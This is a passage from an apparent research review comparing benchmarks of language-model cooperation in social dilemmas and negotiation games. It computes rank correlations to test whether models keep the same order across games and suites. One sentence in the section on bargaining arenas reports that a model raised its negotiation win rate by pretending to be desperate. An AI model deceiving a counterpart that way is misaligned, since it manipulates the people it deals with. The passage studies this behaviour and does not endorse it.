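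The commons game does require a sacrifice. Players can each take up to 10 tokens from a pool of 100, and the experimenter triples whatever is left and divides it equally. Each player gets 30 tokens if nobody takes any, and 10 if everyone takes the full 10. But a player gets back only 0.3 tokens for each one they leave in the pool. In a second version, players can give up one token to take two away from a member of their own group who took too much.

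The team-production game, which Kumar and colleagues call O-Ring, is again mainly a coordination problem. Players withdraw resources from a shared pool to do their work, and each team's output depends on the product of its members' contributions, so one idle member reduces it to zero. Each player earns a reward of 20 tokens only if both teams produce at least 50 units. By the published formula, if everyone withdraws 6 units, each team produces 54 and the project succeeds. If one player withdraws only 5, that player's team produces about 46 and everyone loses the reward, so nobody gains by cutting back.

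The table lists all six games. The last column shows how much closer the models came to the social optimum than in the collective-risk game. These figures come from a regression on distance from the optimum, on the same 0-to-1 scale as before.

| Game | Best choice for the group | Can a selfish player gain by deviating from it? | Results near the optimum | Closer than in collective-risk by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
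| Weakest-link | Effort of 10 | No | 64% | 0.52 |
| Team production | Withdraw 6 | No | Not stated | 0.31 |
| Public goods | Give everything to the team pool | Yes | Not stated | 0.15 |
| Commons | Take nothing | Yes | Under 1% | 0.05 |
| Commons with penalties | Take nothing | Yes, unless penalties deter it | 3% | 0.00 |
| Collective-risk | Give just enough to reach the target | No | 17% | 0 |

Among the four games with published shares, models came near the optimum more often in the two where a selfish player has no reason to deviate if the others cooperate. This pattern is consistent with models understanding the incentives, and is little evidence that they generally want to help the group. Kumar and colleagues conclude that language models have no uniform prosocial bias.

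However, that conclusion is about the average level of cooperation and is little evidence about ranking. The regression can't show changes in rank either, because it assumes that a game has the same effect on every model. In the regression, moving from the collective-risk game to the weakest-link game changes the distance from the optimum by 0.52. The standard deviation between model families is 0.08, and making a model ten times larger brings it 0.06 closer to the optimum. The game therefore affects the score much more than the model does, but models could still rank the same in every game.

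The paper shows each model's results in a chart rather than a table, but it gives ranges for two groups of models.

| Models | Effort in the weakest-link game (more is better) | Tokens taken in the commons game (fewer is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B, Gemma-3-1B | 9.9 to 10.0 | 9.5 to 10.0 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B, Llama-3.3-70B, Phi-4 | 6.1 to 9.5 | 4.1 to 5.3 |

Each of the three small models beats all three larger ones in the weakest-link game but does worse than all of them in the commons game, so at least nine of the 15 pairs among these six models change order. Kumar and colleagues chose the six to illustrate a contrast, so they aren't a random sample. The small models also tend to pick extreme numbers, which explains much of the reversal. Random error is an unlikely explanation, because the estimates settle after about 20 simulations and rewording the prompt changed the average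 distance from the optimum by only 0.007.

### Two smaller batteries with published scores

A few batteries report a score for each model in each game. The basic dilemmas that Tewolde and colleagues used don't help show whether models keep their rank, since nearly every model defects in them.

*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) tested eight models in one-shot games, with 100 trials per game. It compared ordinary models with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Three of the games measured cooperation: a prisoner's dilemma, a four-player public goods game, and the dictator game, in which one player divides some money and the other has to accept the result.

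| Model | Share given in the dictator game (%) | Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma (%) | Cooperation in the public goods game (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 49.6 | 95 | 96 |
| o1 | 42.0 | 16 | 20 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 47.3 | 96 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 29.7 | 3 | 2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 48.8 | 3 | 23 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 27.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41.0 | 100 | 99 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (extended thinking) | 32.1 | 96 | 93 |

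The rho values calculated from these scores are 0.88 between the prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game, 0.60 between the public goods and dictator games, and 0.29 between the prisoner's dilemma and the dictator game. The prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game, both social dilemmas, rank the models similarly, as expected if models have separate dispositions for different families of games. The dictator game belongs to a different family because the other player has no choice to make. DeepSeek-V3 gave away almost half its money in that game but cooperated in only 3 of 100 prisoner's dilemmas.

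The figure of 0.88 is less precise than it looks. Four models cooperated at least 93 percent of the time in both dilemmas, and the other four at most 23 percent of the time. The two groups are the same in both games, but models within the top group differ by only a few trials out of 100. The eight entries are also four pairs of related models, and in each pair the reasoning version cooperated less in all three games. Part of the agreement in rank could therefore come from a shared effect of reasoning.

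Models' willingness to punish selfish players seems to be separate from their willingness to cooperate. DeepSeek-R1 never cooperated in either dilemma, yet it paid to punish a player who had defected against it in 79 of 100 trials, and one who had defected against somebody else in all 100. GPT-4o, which almost always cooperated, punished in 13 trials when it was the victim and in 98 when somebody else was. Counting punishment as support for cooperation would considerably narrow the gap between these two models.

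The clearest disagreement comes from GAMA-Bench, which Huang, Li and colleagues (2024) introduced in *How Far Are We on the Decision-Making of LLMs?* They tested 13 models, all now several generations old, in eight games. Ten copies of a model played each of the simultaneous games for 20 rounds, and they repeated every game five times. Scores run from 0 to 100 according to how close the play is to the strategy the designers consider optimal. In both the public goods game and the diner's dilemma, that strategy is the selfish one, so a high score means little cooperation. A model with a stable disposition should score high in both games or low in both.

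| Model | Public goods score | Diner's dilemma score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100.0 | 35.9 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 89.2 | 0.9 |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 83.7 | 79.9 |
| Qwen2-72B | 81.3 | 0.0 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 27.6 | 76.4 |
| GPT-3.5 (oldest version) | 17.7 | 67.0 |

Across all 13 models, rho between the two games is −0.20, calculated from the published scores. GPT-4 Turbo was selfish in the public goods game, where it kept most of its tokens, but cooperative in the other game, where it nearly always ordered the cheap dish. The oldest GPT-3.5 did the opposite in both games. Huang and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 was cautious about spending money. That caution would look selfish in the first game and cooperative in the second.

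The public goods scores agree much better with scores from games that test something else. Their rho is 0.88 with a group version of the Nash demand game, which is scored by how close the players' claims come to the exact total. It is 0.70 with a game in which players try to guess two-thirds of the average guess and lower guesses score higher. Both values were again calculated for this report. By Campbell and Fiske's standard, the public goods scores lack discriminant validity because they match the scores from two reasoning tests better than those from another social dilemma.

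General ability can't explain the whole pattern, though. The models that were best at dividing the money tended to score worse in the diner's dilemma (rho = −0.47), even though a capable and selfish player should do well in both. Some of the apparent generosity in the public goods game was probably confusion, since one version of GPT-3.5 contributed similar amounts even when contributions earned no return. When Huang and colleagues told this model to think step by step, its score rose by 14.9 points in the public goods game and by 78.5 in the diner's dilemma. It became more selfish in both games, even though they rank the 13 models very differently.

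## Do separately built benchmarks put the same models in the same order?

Models often change rank between games that share a prompt format and scoring code. Rankings from separate teams could differ for more reasons, because the teams also use different games, partners and instructions. The teams mostly tested different models, and none of the studies below correlates its ranking with another team's cooperation scores, so this section compares tables that the teams published independently.

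### Where the suites overlap

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* has the longest list of scores, with cooperation rates for 25 models from a battery of 38 games. Other suites that test some of the same models include CoopEval and Li and Shirado's one-shot games, both described earlier, and three not yet described. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (Pechon-Elkins and Chun, 2026) uses a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which players exchange messages, and can make promises, before every move. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025), groups of seven identical agents play a public goods game with optional rewards and punishments. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) tests whether ten copies of a model will share information when sharing has no downside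 for them.

| Suite | Game | Partners | Instructions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 38-game battery | Ten cooperation games, mostly ten rounds with a known end | Other models, copies, fixed strategies | Rules and history, no system prompt | Cooperation rate |
| Li and Shirado | Prisoner's dilemma and public goods, one round | No chance to react to them | Rules of a single round | Cooperation rate |
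| Tewolde and colleagues | Four dilemmas, one round | Other models and copies | Maximize own points | Earnings |
| Pechon-Elkins and Chun | Prisoner's dilemma with messages, 15 rounds, hidden end | Other models and copies | Rules and current round number | Win rating, pooled cooperation rate |
| Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues | Public goods with sanctions, 15 rounds | Six anonymous copies | Rules and history, no stated goal | Average contribution |
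| Yadav and colleagues | Sharing information, 20 rounds | Nine copies | Maximize the group's revenue and cooperate | Tasks completed |
| Piatti and colleagues | Shared resource, 12 months | Four copies | Wording meant to favor neither greed nor cooperation | Survival and yield |

The next table lists twelve models with results from at least two suites. For the game with sanctions, contributions are given as a percentage of the maximum. The figures for costless helping come from a version of the experiment that isolates willingness to help. In the win ratings, a lower number means a model defected less than its partners did.

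| Model | 38-game battery (%) | One-shot prisoner's dilemma / public goods (%) | Public goods with sanctions (%) | Promises game (win rating) | Costless helping (%) | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 69.0 | | | | | Almost 0% in CoopEval |
| GPT-4o Mini | 50.3 | | 74 | 1426 | | |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 39.8 | | | 1480 | | |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 38.5 | | | | 30 | |
| DeepSeek R1 | 36.6 | 0 / 0 | | | 71 | |
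| DeepSeek V3 | 31.0 | 3 / 23 | 72 | 1494 | | |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 28.5 | | | 1582 | 86 | |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 19.9 | | 94 | | | About 100% in another public goods game |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 8.3 | 96 / 100 | | 1446 | | |
| GPT-5 Mini | 6.3 | | | 1574 | 19 | |
| GPT-4o | | 95 / 96 | 69 | | | First in GovSim; about 50% in CoopEval's prisoner's dilemma |
| o3-mini | | | 46 to 63 | | 17 | |

A name such as "DeepSeek V3" can cover several releases, so updates to a model may explain some of the differences between columns.

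### How often two suites agree

Only the battery and the promises game share at least five models with usable scores. Pechon-Elkins and Chun don't give a cooperation rate for each model, but we can use their win ratings instead, because a player finishes ahead in a prisoner's dilemma only by defecting in more rounds than its partner. Ranking the models from lowest to highest win rating gives an approximate order from most to least cooperative.

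| Model | Rank by cooperation in the battery | Rank by lowest win rating | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 5 | 2 | 9 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 6 | 5 | 1 |

The squared rank differences add up to 16, so rho = 1 − 6 × 16 / (6 × 35) = 0.54, calculated here. This is moderate agreement, but two random orderings of six models would agree at least this well about 15 percent of the time. The ratings also have a typical standard error of about 40 points, twice the 20-point gap between GPT-4o Mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash.

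A rank correlation would mean little with fewer than five shared models, so the table counts how many pairs of shared models each suite puts in the same order as the battery. It includes every suite that shares at least three models with the battery. The counts were calculated for this comparison.

| Suite compared with the 38-game battery | Shared models | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|
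| Prisoner's dilemma with promises | 6 | 11 of 15 |
| Costless helping | 4 | 3 of 6 |
| Public goods with sanctions | 3 | 1 of 3 |
| One-shot dilemmas | 3 | 0 of 3 |

In total, 15 of 27 model pairs keep their order, about what chance would produce. This is a rough estimate, because the same few models appear in many pairs and more than half of the pairs come from one comparison. Still, if models had a strong disposition that carried over between suites, a much higher share of pairs should have kept their order.

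### The clearest conflicts

GPT-5 Mini seems to cooperate far more in the promises game than in the battery, where it cooperated 6.3 percent of the time. In the promises game, the seven models together cooperated in 89 to 95 percent of valid moves, from the first rounds to the last. Valid moves exclude empty replies, which the software recorded as defections. Kimi K2, one of the seven, appeared to defect most of the time because it used up its word limit on hidden reasoning and left 78 percent of its replies empty. Only 1 percent of GPT-5 Mini's replies were empty. Pechon-Elkins and Chun report that the models with real responses cooperated 85 to 99.5 percent of the time, so GPT-5 Mini's rate was presumably at least 85 percent.

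Friendlier partners can't fully explain the gap between GPT-5 Mini's cooperation rates in the battery and the promises game. Even when its partner had just cooperated, GPT-5 Mini cooperated only 10.5 percent of the time in the battery. But the two benchmarks disagree mainly about how often GPT-5 Mini cooperates. They rank it similarly among the six models they share, last for cooperation in the battery and second to last in the promises game.

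Claude Sonnet 4.5's cooperation rate also differs widely, from 69 percent in the battery to almost zero in the one-shot games of CoopEval (Tewolde and colleagues), where models are prompted to maximize their own points. The closest match to a one-shot game in the battery is the tenth round, which the model knows is the last. Sonnet cooperated in every first round but in only 32 percent of tenth rounds. Its near-zero rate in CoopEval doesn't show that it ranks low, since nearly all the other models there defect too.

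Gemini 2.0 Flash, by contrast, does change rank. Over 616 trials in the battery, it has the third-lowest cooperation rate of the 25 models. In Li and Shirado's one-shot games, it cooperated in 96 percent of prisoner's dilemmas and in every public goods game. DeepSeek R1, which ranks well above it in the battery, never cooperated in those games. The partners' behavior can't be the main reason, because Gemini cooperated in only 12.8 percent of its opening moves in the battery, before it had seen its partner act.

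Llama 3.3 70B's position also reverses. It ranks fifth from the bottom in the battery but contributed more than any other model in the public goods game with sanctions. *The Memory Curse* (2026) varied how many past rounds a model could see. In its public goods game, Llama contributed at least 99.5 percent of the time when it answered without reasoning first. Gemma-3-12B scored about 100 percent in the same game, so the result confirms that Llama contributes heavily but doesn't show that it contributes more than other models. Both of Llama's high scores come from public goods games, whereas the battery averages ten games of several kinds.

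GPT-4o is the best example of a model that keeps its rank across benchmarks. It was among the most cooperative models in Li and Shirado's dilemmas, had the highest cooperation rate in CoopEval, and came first in GovSim. Its cooperation rate varied widely, from 95 percent in one team's one-shot prisoner's dilemma to about half in another's. In the game with sanctions, it contributed less than the other three ordinary models but more than every reasoning model. Its high rank in CoopEval may be partly due to its age, because the models it faced there were newer.

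### GovSim's three stories

GovSim partly tests whether wording alone changes the order of models. Its fishery, pasture and pollution scenarios have identical mathematics but different stories. Piatti and colleagues ran each model five times on each story, for 15 runs per model. The table converts their pooled survival rates into numbers of runs.

| Model | Runs that lasted all 12 months | Average survival in months |
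|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8 of 15 | 9.3 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 7 of 15 | 6.9 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 6 of 15 | 6.6 |
| Qwen-110B | 3 of 15 | 4.5 |
| GPT-4 | 1 of 15 | 3.9 |
| Qwen-72B | 0 of 15 | 1.8 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 0 of 15 | 1.3 |
| GPT-3.5 and Mixtral-8x7B | 0 of 15 | 1.1 |
| Claude 3 Haiku, Llama-3-8B, Llama-3-70B, Mistral-7B | 0 of 15 | 1.0 |

Models did better in the fishery than in the other two stories, and the stronger models' success varied from story to story. Piatti and colleagues suggest that the fishery may be easier because it has one quantity to track, fish, while the pasture has both grass and sheep. The order within a single story is uncertain because each model had only five runs per story, so one run changes its survival rate by 20 percentage points. Even over all 15 runs, neighboring models in the top three are only one run apart. The pooled results still clearly separate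 a few models that sometimes sustain the resource from many that almost never do.

Ability probably explains much of that separation. A model's skill at forming beliefs about other agents, measured in separate tests, correlated at 0.83 with how long its community survived. Selfish agents who planned well would also have reason to preserve the lake, so survival doesn't require concern for others.

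None of these models is in the 38-game battery, but GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-3.5 and Mixtral-8x7B appear in the older battery by Huang and colleagues. GPT-4 Turbo did far better than the other two in GovSim. In the older battery, it was much more cooperative than either in the diner's dilemma but much more selfish in the public goods game. GovSim's ranking of GPT-4 Turbo above the other two therefore agrees with the first game and contradicts the second.

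### Helping when it costs nothing

Yadav and colleagues removed the incentive to be selfish, so their test isn't a social dilemma. Ten copies of a model hold different pieces of information, and each copy has tasks that require four pieces. A copy can request pieces from the others and send its own, and it keeps whatever it sends. It gains nothing by withholding a piece and loses nothing by sending one, but only the recipient earns anything from the exchange. The researchers prompt every copy to maximize the group's total revenue and to cooperate.

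A simple program that asks for everything it needs and answers every request completes about 204 tasks in 20 rounds. The first column of scores below shows each model's output as a percentage of that total. Low output could come from refusing to help or from poor organization, so Yadav and colleagues ran two more versions. In one, software made all the requests and the models only had to answer them. In the other, software answered all the requests and the models had to ask for information and submit their work.

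| Model | Normal version (%) | Software makes requests: tests helping (%) | Software answers requests: tests competence (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.9 | 99.1 | 89.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.7 | 90.7 | 80.3 |
| o3-mini | 50.4 | 17.2 | 92.1 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 45.8 | 70.5 | 75.5 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 38.6 | 18.6 | 95.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.5 | 86.4 | 25.6 |
| o3 | 16.9 | 15.2 | 94.9 |
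| GPT-4.1 Mini | 5.8 | 30.1 | 14.4 |

The paper emphasizes that o3, the more capable model, reached only 17 percent of the maximum in the normal version, while o3-mini reached 50 percent. This difference isn't good evidence that o3 is less willing to help, because the two models scored almost the same when tested on helping alone, where both did very badly, and on competence alone.

Across the eight models, scores for helping and competence are negatively correlated (rho = −0.48, calculated for this report). General ability therefore doesn't explain why some models scored well on helping. Yadav and colleagues also found almost no relation between output in the normal version and a popular ranking of chatbots by human preference (rho = 0.08).

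o3-mini's helping score may depend on the number or form of the requests it receives. In the normal version, it answered 95 percent of requests truthfully. When software made the requests, asking every listed holder for every missing piece each round, o3-mini's groups completed only 17 percent of the possible tasks. A fixed unwillingness to help doesn't explain the difference well.

Separating helping from competence also changes the comparison with the battery. In the normal version, GPT-5 Mini ranks second among the four shared models and GPT-4.1 Mini ranks last. On helping alone, GPT-5 Mini is the least cooperative, as it is in the battery, but the other three are in reverse order. The battery ranks GPT-4.1 Mini first, DeepSeek R1 second and Gemini 2.5 Flash third, while the helping measure ranks Gemini 2.5 Flash first, DeepSeek R1 second and GPT-4.1 Mini third.

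### Do reasoning models cooperate less?

A general claim about types of models might hold across suites even if individual models change rank. The best-known claim is that reasoning models cooperate less, and the public goods game with sanctions seems to support it. Each round, every agent receives 20 tokens and joins one of two groups. Contributions earn a 60 percent return, which the group's members share equally. In one of the groups, members can also spend one token to give another member one token or take three away.

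| Model | Type | Average contribution (of 20) | Average payoff per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | Ordinary | 18.7 | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o Mini | Ordinary | 14.9 | 41.4 |
| DeepSeek V3 | Ordinary | 14.3 | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | Ordinary | 13.7 | 48.1 |
| o3-mini, high effort | Reasoning | 12.6 | 37.0 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | Reasoning | 11.1 | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, low effort | Reasoning | 9.3 | 43.7 |
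| o1-preview | Reasoning | 9.2 | 43.5 |
| o1-mini | Reasoning | 5.4 | 39.8 |

Every ordinary model contributed more than every reasoning model. But the two sets also differ by developer, since all the reasoning models come from OpenAI and half of the ordinary ones don't. When Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues varied the reasoning effort of a single model, o3-mini, it contributed more at higher settings.

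The extra contributions didn't make the groups better off. At high effort, o3-mini's payoff was below the 40 tokens that agents get when nobody contributes. The published averages and the rules imply that its contributions alone would have brought the average payoff to about 47.5 tokens, so punishment must have destroyed around 10 tokens per agent each round. If cooperation is measured by payoff, o3-mini did worse with more effort.

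Li and Shirado's paired models allow a fairer test because each pair comes from the same company. The reasoning version cooperated less every time, but the drop in the prisoner's dilemma ranged from 3 or 4 percentage points for DeepSeek and Claude to 79 for OpenAI and 93 for Google. DeepSeek's drop could not have been much larger, because DeepSeek V3 almost never cooperated.

The 38-game battery also has three pairs, and the effect nearly disappears.

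| Pair | Without reasoning (%) | With reasoning (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 39.8 | 39.3 | −0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 28.5 | 26.5 | −2.0 |
| DeepSeek V3 and R1 | 31.0 | 36.6 | +5.6 |

The first two changes are well within the margin of error. DeepSeek R1's higher rate came from forgiving its partner more often: it cooperated after 22.8 percent of defections, compared with 8.8 percent for V3. After a partner cooperated, R1 cooperated slightly less often than V3 (50.7 against 54.8 percent).

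Kumar and colleagues note that their results from 41 models differ from the finding in *Corrupted by Reasoning*. On their 0-to-1 scale of distance from the social optimum, reasoning versions were 0.021 farther away, with a 95 percent interval from −0.067 to 0.110. This is weak evidence of no effect, because the upper end of the interval is nearly twice the benefit they found from making a model ten times larger. The estimate also averages over six games, including coordination games in which clearer thinking should help, and that benefit could hide a harmful effect in the dilemmas. Their estimate for asking a model to think step by step was also near zero and much more precise (0.003, interval −0.002 to 0.008), but prompting a model to reason isn't the same as training it to.

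One-shot games may no longer show whether reasoning makes newer models less cooperative. In the unmodified dilemmas of Tewolde and colleagues, recent models defected with or without reasoning, so there was no cooperation for reasoning to reduce.

The evidence supports the narrower claim that reasoning sharply reduced cooperation in some models from 2024 and early 2025, in games with a single round or anonymous partners. Reasoning had no consistent effect in the battery, where most games repeat with the same partner.

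The evidence that larger models cooperate more is more consistent. The forum post *LLMs play prisoner's Dilemma* describes a tournament of more than 100 models and about 10,000 repeated games, in which larger models defected less than smaller ones from the same series. In the battery's GPT-4.1 series, the full model likewise cooperated the most and Nano the least. In GovSim, Claude 3 Opus outlasted Sonnet and Haiku, and Kumar and colleagues found that larger models played closer to the social optimum. There are exceptions, such as the game with sanctions, where GPT-4o contributed slightly less than GPT-4o Mini. Larger models are also generally more capable, so the pattern could just as easily reflect better understanding of the games as greater willingness to cooperate.

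### Strategies written in advance

*Not a Monolith* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026) compared models from four Chinese laboratories by having each model write complete strategies for a repeated prisoner's dilemma instead of choosing moves. Each model was asked for 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies. A single outside model, GPT-5.4 Mini, turned them all into code, which kept differences in coding skill from affecting the comparison.

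The strategies then competed in a simulated population of twelve agents, four of each type. Agents that earned more were more likely to be copied, and each run continued until only one type remained. The score is the share of 500 runs in which the aggressive type took over, so a lower number is better for cooperation. The three columns cover strategies written from a direct request, strategies written from a request disguised as a real-world situation such as a trade negotiation, and strategies that the model had criticized and rewritten.

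| Model | Direct request (%) | Disguised request (%) | Rewritten strategies (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | 1 | 14 | 12 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 | 18 | 13 |
| GLM-5.1 | 8 | 21 | 23 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9 | 13 | 16 |

Four of the six differences between models were statistically significant with the direct request. Zúñiga Bolívar concludes that the laboratory, rather than the country, determines how cooperative a model is. But the study tested one model per laboratory, so it can't separate the laboratory's influence from the model's. The order also depends on the prompt. DeepSeek has the highest rate of aggressive takeovers with the direct request and the lowest with the disguised one.

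This score doesn't measure a model's own willingness to cooperate, because the prompts dictated each strategy's attitude. Qwen3-Max did best with the direct request partly because its aggressive strategies never cooperated with anyone, earned less than half as much as its cooperative strategies, and died out. A model that wrote subtler aggressive strategies could get a worse score without being less cooperative itself.

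None of the other suites compared here gives a cooperation score for any of these four models. Zúñiga Bolívar lists, for comparison, earlier results for Western models, obtained with a different method of turning strategies into code. In those results, Claude 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash both have an aggressive takeover rate of 2 percent, but in the 38-game battery the Claude 4.6 models cooperated about 71 percent of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash 28.5 percent.

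## Does cooperating in dilemmas go with conceding in negotiations?

A player who defects in a social dilemma makes the group poorer, but a seller who holds out for a higher price only changes how the gain is divided, as long as the two sides still reach a deal. Conceding in a negotiation is therefore not the same as cooperating in a dilemma. Models that cooperate in dilemmas might still concede more in negotiations, for example because the same training made them accommodating in both settings. There is less evidence on this than on dilemmas, and some of it conflicts.

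### Creating value and claiming it

*PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) adapts negotiation exercises from a business school into a benchmark for language models. Each side has a walk-away payoff, which is what it gets without a deal, and its surplus is whatever it earns above that. The two surpluses add up to the "total pie". The benchmark separately measures how well negotiators create value, by enlarging the pie, and how well they claim value, by raising their own share of it.

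An invented example shows how cooperating can differ from conceding. A job candidate and an employer must agree on a work location and a start date. The candidate gets 80 points for working from home, and the employer gets 20 for having the candidate in the office. The employer gets 80 points for an early start, and the candidate gets 20 for a late one. A halfway solution on either issue gives each side half of its points for that issue. Without a deal, both sides get nothing.

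| What the candidate does | Candidate's points | Employer's points | Total | Candidate's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives way on both issues | 0 | 100 | 100 | 0% |
| Meets the employer halfway on both | 50 | 50 | 100 | 50% |
| Insists on working from home, gives way on the date | 80 | 80 | 160 | 50% |
| Insists on working from home, moves halfway on the date | 90 | 40 | 130 | 69% |
| Refuses to move on either, and the employer walks away | 0 | 0 | 0 | None |

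Meeting halfway on every issue wastes 60 points because each side gives up half of what it cares about most. The total is much larger when the candidate insists on working from home. Even if the candidate also haggles over the date and ends up with 69 percent of the gain, the total is still larger than if the candidate gives way on everything. It falls to zero only if the candidate's firmness prevents a deal.

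A cooperative model could therefore create more total value in a negotiation, take a smaller share of it, do both or do neither. A benchmark that reports only who got more can't distinguish a generous model from one that is bad at bargaining.

### Demands and offers in the 38-game battery

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* makes the most direct claim, suggesting that cooperativeness and aggressiveness in negotiation are independent traits. Its tests include three negotiation games. According to the paper, a model that cooperates 70 percent of the time in the prisoner's dilemma doesn't demand less in bargaining. When models bargained with one another, their demands clustered between 32 and 51 percent of the total, whatever their cooperation rates.

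A narrow range of demands doesn't show that demands are unrelated to cooperation. If four models cooperated 70, 50, 30 and 10 percent of the time and demanded 0.32, 0.38, 0.45 and 0.51 respectively, their demands would all fall within the reported range, but the rank correlation between cooperation and demands would be −1.

The range also leaves out the models that matter most for the claim, the four Claude models with cooperation rates near 70 percent. It comes only from the 16 models that played one another, and the most cooperative of these, Gemini 3 Flash, had a rate of 56.8 percent.

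Another result in the same paper, however, is what we would expect if cooperative models conceded more. Anthropic has the highest average cooperation rate of the seven companies. Its models demanded 32 to 41 percent in the Nash demand game, all in the lower half of the 32 to 51 percent range, and offered 40 to 50 percent in the ultimatum game. OpenAI's newest models demanded more and offered less, and two of its newer models, GPT-5 Mini and GPT-5 Nano, have the lowest cooperation rates of all.

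Both statements could be true if the two companies differ but cooperation and demands are otherwise unrelated. Comparing two companies is close to comparing two data points. The paper gives no figures for how much more the OpenAI models demanded, no correlation between cooperation and demands, and no table of demands by model.

The missing figure is the rank correlation between cooperation rate and average demand across all 25 models, measured against the same fixed opponents. A strongly negative value would mean that cooperative models concede more. A value near zero would suggest that the two are unrelated, although 25 models are too few to rule out a moderate relationship. Repeating the calculation within each company would show whether any link is more than a difference between Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic's four frontier models cooperate about 30 percentage points more often than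 its two Haiku models, so they should also demand less if cooperation and concession go together.

Even a clear correlation would need careful interpretation, because a low demand isn't always good for the pair. In the battery's Nash demand game, two players divide 100 tokens. If each demands 32, 36 tokens go unclaimed. If each demands 50, they claim all 100, but if each demands 51, both get nothing.

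A low demand can also be selfish. Suppose the partner demands 50 tokens half the time and 60 the other half. Demanding 50 succeeds half the time and earns 25 tokens on average, while demanding 40 always succeeds and earns 40, so a purely selfish player facing this uncertainty should ask for less than half.

Ultimatum offers have the same problem, since a selfish proposer who expects the responder to reject a low offer has good reason to offer 40 percent. The dictator game removes that reason because the other player can't refuse. The battery includes both games, so comparing each model's offers in the two would help separate generosity from caution.

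Average behavior suggests some connection. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (Teo, 2026) reviewed fifteen studies that compared language models with people. On average, the models made more equal offers, rejected fewer unfair ones and cooperated more often than people did. But these averages don't show that the most cooperative models also make the most equal offers.

Kitadai and colleagues found that as models' reasoning improved, their play in the ultimatum game moved closer to the theoretical solution, in which the proposer offers almost nothing. Li and Shirado found that reasoning also reduced cooperation in their one-shot dilemmas. If better reasoning lowers both offers and cooperation, the two could be correlated across models even if they don't both reflect concern for others.

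### What later bargaining arenas add

Bianchi and colleagues tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2.1 and Claude 2 on the early NegotiationArena platform. They judged GPT-4 the best negotiator overall, and found that a model could substantially raise its win rate by pretending to be desperate. Whether GPT-4 also outdoes GPT-3.5 at cooperating depends on the game. Versions of GPT-4 did better than versions of GPT-3.5 in GovSim and cooperated more in the diner's dilemma, but cooperated less in the public goods game. These benchmarks share too few models to establish whether good negotiators tend to cooperate.

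*PieArena* is more informative because it measures creating value separately from claiming it. It covers 13 models, which exchange messages for up to six rounds without seeing each other's preferences. To measure value creation, Zhu and colleagues had each model negotiate a job offer with a copy of itself 20 times. Twenty-three pairs of business students negotiating the same offer averaged 87.4 percent of the largest possible joint gain.

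Four models in the 38-game battery also have results for value creation. The last column comes from runs in which added software prompted the model to track its counterpart's preferences and plan its own tactics.

| Model | Cooperation in the battery (%) | Joint gain, model alone (% of maximum) | Joint gain with planning software (% of maximum) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 70.4 | 80.0 | 90.3 |
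| Gemini 3 Pro | 56.2 | Significantly above the students | No significant change |
| GPT-4.1 | 53.7 | 80.5 | 89.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 28.5 | 75.4 | 86.0 |

Without the software, four of the six pairs of models are in the same order on cooperation and joint gain. Both mismatches involve Claude Opus 4.5, the most cooperative of the four models, which created less value than Gemini 3 Pro and half a point less than GPT-4.1. With the software, Opus moved slightly ahead of GPT-4.1. Gemini 2.5 Flash was last on both measures, so the results are compatible with a positive relationship, but four models are too few to establish one.

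Joint gain probably depends at least as much on skill as on goodwill. Opus improved by ten percentage points when it had help with tracking and planning, which is easier to explain as better problem-solving than as a change in its willingness to cooperate. Models that calculated accurately also tended to achieve more joint gain. GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 got at least 99.6 percent of their calculations right and achieved 96.0 and 92.4 percent of the possible gain. Grok 3, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash got 5 to 15 percent of their calculations right and achieved 75 to 85 percent of the gain. Across these five models, rho between accuracy and joint gain is 0.8, calculated here from the published figures.

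To measure claiming, Zhu and colleagues had different models negotiate with each other and estimated a skill level for each from the shares they obtained. The expected share is

share = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)),

where x is the model's skill minus its opponent's, plus adjustments for who speaks first and which role the model plays. These adjustments matter. In a negotiation over the price of a contractor's work, the estimated role effect was 0.477. A model in the favored role would therefore be expected to get about 62 percent of the gain from an equally skilled opponent. A raw comparison of shares could mistake that advantage for toughness.

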